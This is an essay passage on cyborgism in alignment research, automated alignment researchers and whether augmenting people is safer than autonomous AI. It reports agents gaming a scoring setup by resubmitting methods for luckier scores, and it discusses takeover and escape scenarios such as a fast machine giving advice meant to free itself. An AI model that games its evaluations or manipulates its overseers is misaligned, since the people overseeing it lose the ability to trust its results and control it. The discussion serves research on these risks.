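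Their limit is also hard to place. In their table of agent levels, a program that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, but in their argument it must also do so beyond limits set in advance. A coding agent that tests its own programs in a sealed copy of a project is fully autonomous by the first definition and may be acceptable by the second. Developers now use agents that write and run code every day, so only the second definition could still serve as a rule. Applying it would mean checking whether the agent can act outside the sealed copy.

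Such a rule would also permit an ambulance computer that runs no code of its own and whose dispatcher approves every order unread.

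## What is cyborgism in alignment research?

In cyborgism, a person makes a choice every few sentences while a language model writes. This is the opposite extreme from a dispatcher who approves every order unread and so adds nothing to the decisions. *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous janus (2023), proposed the method as a way to speed up alignment research, the work on making AI systems do what people intend. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Connor Leahy of the AI safety company Conjecture coined the term "cyborgism".

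Kees and janus were responding partly to OpenAI's plan to have AI assistants do much of alignment research while people supervised. They expected that by default a powerful autonomous agent would eventually take control from humanity. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before then, without hastening the takeover. They argued that building an artificial researcher would hasten it, because such a researcher needs the same abilities as a dangerous agent.

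### Why a base model

Companies usually make a chat assistant by first training a base model, which only continues text, and then tuning it to answer helpfully. If someone types a question into a base model, it may continue with five more questions, since a list of questions is also a plausible document.

Kees and janus wrote that, compared with an agent, such a model has no steady goal, loses the thread of a long text, knows little about the present situation and is unreliable. They thought each weakness had a useful side. A model without a goal will continue any line of thought. It starts afresh whenever the user replaces the text, whereas people get stuck in their own habits. It can write as any character and accept any premise. Its output is uneven, but a researcher can keep only the rare good passages.

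"Cyborgism" proposes that the person supply the goals and judgement and the model supply varied text. It opposes further tuning, which narrows what a model will write and makes it more like an agent. It also disagrees with Karnofsky, who considered a machine that only gives advice safe enough to build. It argues that a machine that answers questions well needs most of an agent's abilities, so research on one speeds up the other.

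### Steering by selection

The method grew out of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. While playing it in 2020, janus found that the model's first continuation was usually far worse than what it could produce in several tries. janus built a tool that showed up to a dozen continuations at once, and then a program called Loom. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) described an interface of this kind for writing fiction. socketteer's *loom*, the program's public code page, describes it as a tree-based writing interface and warns that it is unstable and poorly documented.

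A session works like this:

1. The researcher writes an opening for a document whose next pages would help her, such as a forum thread in which experts criticise a proposal.
2. Loom gets several continuations from the model, all starting at the same point.
3. She picks the most promising one, or asks for more if none will do. janus often needed fewer than five and sometimes more than 100.
4. She may change a word or begin a sentence herself. Then she repeats the process from the end of the chosen passage, usually within a paragraph.
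5. Loom keeps the rejected branches, so she can return to any of them later.

The largest tree janus made this way ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single path was about 300 pages.

Suppose one in five of a model's paragraphs is good enough to build on. The model writing alone would produce ten good paragraphs in a row about once in ten million attempts. A person who has the model retry each paragraph until it is good would need about 50 paragraphs in total to get ten good ones.

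Ashby's measure of selection gives a rough estimate of how much the researcher contributes. Choosing one of eight continuations takes 3 bits, so 40 such choices take 120 bits, which is like picking one path out of about 10³⁶. If each continuation is 100 words long, the researcher reads 32,000 words to produce a 4,000-word text. Choosing the best of eight complete 4,000-word essays would take just as much reading, but only 3 bits of selection. Frequent small choices therefore give her much more control for the same amount of reading.

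The 120 bits are a maximum, because a choice counts only if the options differ in a way that matters. If the eight continuations always express only two ideas, each choice is worth one bit and the total is 40. This is one reason janus preferred base models, whose continuations vary more than those of tuned models. Even 120 bits is little compared with the information in the text. By a common estimate, English carries about one bit per letter, so 4,000 words contain some 20,000 bits. The researcher decides where the argument goes, but nearly all of those bits come from the model.

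### What the authors feared

Kees and janus worried most that their tools would also help people who make AI more capable. They suggested avoiding public demonstrations, keeping some code secret and, if necessary, abandoning the project. They admitted that such barriers would probably work less well as the tools became more useful.

They also feared that they might end up building agents. They compared their position to that of missile designers, who can improve a missile's shape and aim only so far before they are tempted to let a computer steer it. Loom creates a similar temptation because it records each choice a researcher makes along with the alternatives she rejected. Developers use such comparisons to tune models, so her sessions could train a model to make her choices for her.

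Another risk is that people may struggle to separate their own judgement from the model's. Kees and janus warned that people might build systems in which the human is not really in charge, because nobody has a precise account of what being in charge means. One commenter considered this the most fundamental objection. Another, Flipnash, who had done something similar, described losing the boundary between his own thoughts and the generated text, and warned of lost sleep and despair. janus agreed that the work was psychologically risky and thought that only resilient people should do it, but said that seeing several continuations at once helped because it showed how arbitrary each one was.

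A researcher who reads 32,000 words of a model's text may begin to prefer what it tends to write. She would still make 40 choices, but we could learn less from them about what she wanted at the start.

### What the critics said

Some readers doubted that the method could speed up research much. Reading 32,000 words at 240 words a minute takes more than two hours, and a faster model does not shorten that time. One commenter cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the steps that can't be sped up limit the total gain. He would have been very surprised by even a 50 percent improvement, which would require the model to do a third of the work entirely on its own.

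The reply is that the law assumes people keep doing the same work. Like Engelbart, Kees and janus hoped for kinds of thinking that people could not do before, but neither they nor he had measured that larger gain.

Another commenter thought they had been too quick to dismiss tuning as a way for companies to avoid embarrassing headlines. If a model writes, unprompted, that men are doctors and women are nurses, it has learned something false, and a researcher might not want it as a thinking partner. Another problem is that nearly all of the most capable models on sale are tuned to act as assistants or agents, so researchers who want a base model usually have to accept a weaker one.

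### Results, and what happened after 2023

Kees and janus called much of their evidence anecdotal. Most of it came from janus, who had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and then largely stopped. janus said this had not been "massively directly helpful" for alignment research because the model was still too weak. But janus credited those months with an early understanding of language models, including why they solve problems better when they write out their reasoning, an insight dated to 2020, two years before it was widely recognised. If that is right, the benefit was real, but anyone who spent hours a day with GPT-3 might have gained it without Loom.

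According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to cyborgism, two training programmes for safety researchers, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, included the subject in 2023. The Alignment Forum's *Cyborgism* collection contains six posts, all from the first half of that year. Kees published another interface, Pantheon, with Sofia Vanhanen in July 2024. The public version of Loom was already old and hard to use in 2023, and janus offered the newer versions privately. This suited the authors' caution but made their claims harder to check. Nobody appears to have compared the work of researchers who used Loom with that of similar researchers who did not.

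Part of the proposal's premise is also outdated. In 2023, language models could not follow a research goal for hours, so it made sense for a person to set the goal and keep the work on track. Companies have since trained models to work toward a goal for hours on their own.

### Handing the research to agents

In 2023 OpenAI also set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes two reasons for trying. People will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team and now leads one at Anthropic, thinks it is much easier to build a trustworthy alignment researcher about as good as a human one.

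*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a way to retrain a small model, waited for a monitoring program to approve the code, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. The agents could read one another's results.

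The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. They combined several tests so that a method had to improve all of them. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another scored 40, and a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

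The best method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults, and it kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent.

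Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could try again after failing, whereas the people submitted an idea once and never saw a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas for each fault.

A second experiment bears more directly on steering. In 30 runs the agents started from a human idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. But a single starting idea is much less steering than Loom allows, and the agents could drop it after giving it a fair try.

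People had also already made the most important choices, namely which faults to work on and which tests would count as success. The results show the limits of those tests. The retrained models followed instructions less well for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the check on general abilities missed this because it could detect only larger drops. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to faults that existing tests can measure.

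OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its research staff. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. These measurements of everyday work show that people still steer the agents, but not how the tasks would have ended without that steering.

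### Where human direction still makes a difference

The clearest measured effect in late 2026 comes from a task without a ready-made test. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create benchmarks, sets of problems meant to be hard for AI systems but fair. The agent revised each benchmark ten times, using the solvers' scores and criticism from other AI judges. The researchers then gave the best version to Claude Opus 5, which had not helped make it, with a low score indicating a hard benchmark.

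| What a person supplied | Judging replies to reviewers | Avoiding dead-end research ideas |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on what to test | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 65.9 | 84.4 |

With no direction, the agent picked its own subject, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0, so the benchmark was nearly useless. That is a weak baseline because it was a single run on a different subject. The two rows of the table are a better comparison, but the detailed version also came with a list of good sources, which may explain some of its advantage. One sentence from a person helped much less than a page of instructions.

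This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose agents needed no human direction once people had defined success. Li's agents needed human direction to define it. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes the same distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He expects agents to take over running experiments fairly soon, but he groups benchmark design with conceptual work, which depends on judgement about what researchers are aiming for.

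*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) tested how well automated researchers could reconstruct people's decisions in AI research. They scored 0.49 on empirical analyses but only 0.18 on benchmarks and evaluations, and more detailed directions helped. A low score does not prove that the automated researchers chose badly, since they may have found another good approach.

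The evidence that a single well-timed intervention helps is weaker. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes an automated system for improving models that had stalled at 23.33 percent on a mathematics competition. After one piece of expert advice, it reached 26.67 percent, while the unguided run stayed at 23.33 percent for the rest of its 12 hours. The competition has 30 problems, so the difference is probably one extra problem solved.

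People may also add variety. *Atria Dawn* (2026) argues that agents with the same training share the same blind spots, so running more of them produces more attempts but few new ideas. When Chen's agents worked on models' tendency to agree with users' mistakes, 98 percent of their methods relied on the same training technique. They still improved their scores, which suggests that variety matters less when the target is fixed.

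None of these studies tests the constant, fine-grained steering that Kees and janus had in mind. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the closest support for having a person choose among a machine's options. In work by Straitouri and colleagues, an AI system narrowed the possible actions to a short list, a person chose from it, and together they did better than either alone. The survey also criticises research systems that advertise a "human in the loop" without specifying what that person checks or how often she is right.

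Some researchers are trying to automate the steering too. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes an automated research loop in robotics that sends every decision about direction to a program encoding one researcher's taste. Kees and janus feared that records of human choices would be used in much this way. If the program works, the researcher can guide many projects at once, but she will no longer see most of the decisions made for her.

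## Would augmenting people be safer than building autonomous machines?

Kees and janus wanted a person to steer the model closely, partly because they feared what a powerful agent would do. Their reasoning is one version of a broader argument that augmenting people is a safer way to gain intellectual power than building machines that act by themselves. Licklider and Engelbart had argued mainly that their systems would be useful.

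The argument responds to a danger that I. J. Good described while interactive computing was still new. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

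Good saw partnership as a step toward this, not a way to avoid it. He expected people working very closely with computers to produce the best intellectual work until someone built the machine, and he thought their successes by about 1980 would attract the money to build it. He also wrote that human survival depended on building it early. The safety case for augmentation depends on stopping at partnership, or at least staying there for a long time. It has four premises.

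1. A joint system whose goals come from a person does what some person wants.
2. People can keep that role as the machine part improves.
3. Augmented people stay competitive with autonomous systems.
4. What those people want is safe enough for everyone else.

The premises also have to hold for different kinds of augmentation. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) discuss technologies with and without brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's nerve cells to a computer. Other writers want to change the brain biologically.

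### Whose goals the system pursues

As Ashby's economic machine illustrates, a person who supplies only the goal may not get what he wants. The best reply is that augmentation lets him do more than set the goal. Engelbart's architect, for example, looks at each change to the building's design and undoes the ones he dislikes. The claim that augmentation is safer is plausible when people work this way, but much less so when an agent takes one instruction and works alone for a day.

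The safety advantage of augmentation is also less clear when many people share a system. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which has a section on intelligence amplification, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) suggested that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. That is speculation, but a company where a thousand employees each direct an assistant can already do things that none of them wanted.

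Biological augmentation keeps the goals inside a human head but might alter them. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that the brain is easy to upset and that the danger of insanity grows the further it moves from its natural design. He and Nate Soares are now more optimistic about modest changes. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that somewhat smarter people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is reasonable for abilities some people already have, but nobody has evidence about people far beyond that range.

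### Whether people can keep the role

Experiments that measure the accuracy of people and machines working together suggest that a person contributes less as the machine improves, and can eventually make the results worse. A law could still require a person to make the decision, but that person might have little time to think. Vinge imagined a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. For each minute they spent on a decision, it would have the equivalent of almost two years to prepare its next piece of advice. He thought it could find advice that seemed helpful and also set it free. This assumes that the machine has the goal of getting free, which Drexler's designs are meant to avoid.

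*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that current trends and incentives could erode people's influence over important social systems little by little, ending in an existential catastrophe. The argument does not depend on hostile machines or a sudden leap in AI.

People can keep their role in each human-AI system and still lose control of the society those systems make up, because nobody chooses the combined effect of their decisions. Suppose a thousand companies each have a manager who makes every decision with an AI adviser, and each manager replaces a few employees every year because her competitors do the same. After twenty years, most people have no job to give them bargaining power, and the government collects its taxes from companies that hardly need workers.

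One reply is that such forecasts assume uninterrupted progress in AI, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in its critique of gradual scenarios. If progress stopped for some decades, people would have time to adapt their institutions. But anyone who makes this reply gives up the idea that people could keep their role while the machines go on improving.

Another reply is to make people smarter too. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that an AI is probably easier to control when the gap in ability between it and its controllers is smaller. Better tools may not narrow that gap if the tools are the AI that needs controlling. Making people smarter would narrow it, if it could be done fast enough.

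### Whether augmented people can keep up

Vinge thought augmentation was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems of developing intelligence in humans. He proposed letting human-computer teams play in chess tournaments five years before Kasparov's match in León. He also wanted decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.

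Yudkowsky took the opposite view in his 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. He compared enhancing people with scaling up a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and thought it would be easier to build the aircraft from scratch. His main example was scanning a brain into a computer neuron by neuron and then improving the copy. The simulation would need far more computing power than the brain has, because it would have to reproduce every biological detail that affects thinking. Improving it would require a thorough understanding of how the brain produces intelligence, and anyone with that understanding and that much computing power could already have built an AI.

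The argument is strong against brain simulation but weak against genetic methods, which copy variants that already exist and require much less understanding. Yudkowsky said he had chosen an extreme case and was not very confident that AI was easier or safer. He separately objected that milder methods, such as raising an average person to an IQ of 140, do not produce anyone smarter than the smartest people already alive. He thought it might be better to find one of those people and have them work on the problem.

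The most detailed recent proposals come from a writer called tsvibt, who argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that amplifying human intelligence would probably reduce existential risk. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt sets a goal of having many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach naturally. Tsvibt's preferred method is to make a baby from a cell with many genetic variants associated with high IQ.

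Researchers can add up such variants into a score, which according to tsvibt explains more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about one third. Raising a cell's score by ten standard deviations would therefore raise the expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has observed, since no living person is likely to score close to ten standard deviations above average.

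Even if it is right, a gain of 50 points would give an average family's child an IQ of 150. About one person in 2,300, or some 3.5 million people worldwide, is already at that level, so Yudkowsky's objection applies. Reaching seven standard deviations would take exceptional parents or much better scores. The method also requires giving the cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active, so that a healthy child develops, and this step is still unsolved.

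tsvibt argues that people could be made smarter even though evolution has not already done it, because some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. A brain that burned more energy would have been a serious handicap when food was scarce, but it is hardly one now.

Time is a bigger problem. A commenter on *new cause area human intelligence amplification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that an enhanced child would not be an active researcher until at least 20 to 25 years after birth. The post argues that producing such researchers ten years sooner would still help if powerful AI is 40 or 50 years away. The commenter finds this only partly convincing, because nobody knows whether there is that much time.

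Brain-computer interfaces could be used on people who are already adults. In 2026 they are still mainly medical devices that restore lost abilities, for example by letting a paralysed person type or move a cursor. tsvibt says current implants have fewer than 10,000 connections and thinks a large effect on problem solving would probably need more than a million. Electrodes also kill more nerve cells than they record from.

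Vinge hoped in 1993 that a link to the brain carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and that one into the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. At one bit per letter, someone reading 240 words a minute takes in about 20 bits a second, so even the slower link would be about five times as fast as reading. But readers are limited mostly by how fast they can understand. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a screen already delivers words to the brain very well. Scientists do not know how the brain stores knowledge and skills, so nobody can load them into it directly.

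Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that augmented people could not compete with unrestrained AI, just as a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology could not have competed with a Model T Ford. They still want to enhance people, but only after governments have stopped frontier AI development, which would give the smarter researchers years or decades to work on alignment. They think that today's scientists, like alchemists, cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right, and that smarter people would notice when they were fooling themselves. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence. But Einstein also spent decades on a unified theory that failed, so great intelligence may not bring the reliability their plan needs.

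The best defence of the premise is that augmented people do not have to outperform machines, because they can use them. If two companies have the same AI and one keeps a person in charge, that company's only disadvantage is the cost of involving her. It can afford this cost as long as she still improves the result, or if the law imposes the same cost on its competitors. Otherwise, competitive pressure favours the company that lets the AI work autonomously.

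### A slower intelligence explosion

Engelbart's regenerative loop has the same form as Good's intelligence explosion, because each round improves the means for carrying out the next. Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Engelbart in their debate on runaway self-improvement. His laboratory, one of the few real attempts at such a loop, used its own tools for years without gaining a growing lead over the rest of computing.

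In Engelbart's loop, people still have to read, think and learn each new tool. If this human work takes a fifth of the total time, then by Amdahl's law even perfect tools can make the whole job at most five times as fast. The new kinds of thinking that Engelbart hoped for might reduce that share.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce wants to change humans themselves. He expects people to edit their own genes with help from narrow AI, then use their improved minds to do the next round of editing. If each round has to wait for children to grow up, a century would allow four or five rounds.

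Augmentation is therefore a slower kind of self-improvement as long as people do an essential part of the work. The slower pace gives them time to examine each round before starting the next. But their part can shrink gradually, with no clear boundary between augmentation and Good's explosion. OpenAI's agents already carry out research tasks for the people who develop OpenAI's models. If the human share of such work fell from a fifth to a fiftieth, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to fifty.

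### Who holds the power

A system that does exactly what its owner wants is only as safe as its owner. Vinge originally hoped to find that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, but gave up that hope. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified person.

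Augmentation could also concentrate power by reducing the number of people a ruler needs. Suppose an unlawful order takes 1,000 officials to carry out, and each independently has a one percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about one in 23,000. If ten officials with excellent machines can do the same work, that chance rises to about 90 percent. This danger exists even if people remain fully in charge of their machines.

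Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people may reasonably fear a power grab by enhanced researchers. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. These conditions are easier to meet by enhancing adults than by tsvibt's preferred method, which begins before anyone can observe the child's character. A project could choose the kindest of these children once they grew up, some twenty years later, but those it didn't choose would be just as clever.

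Being very selective about which families get access would probably be difficult too, according to *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Companies already screen embryos to help parents reduce their children's risk of disease, and the post argues that society has a strong interest in making such technology available to everyone once the expensive early stages are over. Equal access would prevent a small elite from keeping the technology to itself, but even if 99 percent of 10,000 enhanced people were well-meaning, 100 would not be.

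The other 9,900 could keep those 100 in check only if no single person could cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky asked in 2008 whether an evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. That depends partly on how much is publicly known by then about building one, and thousands of brilliant researchers would probably add to that knowledge.
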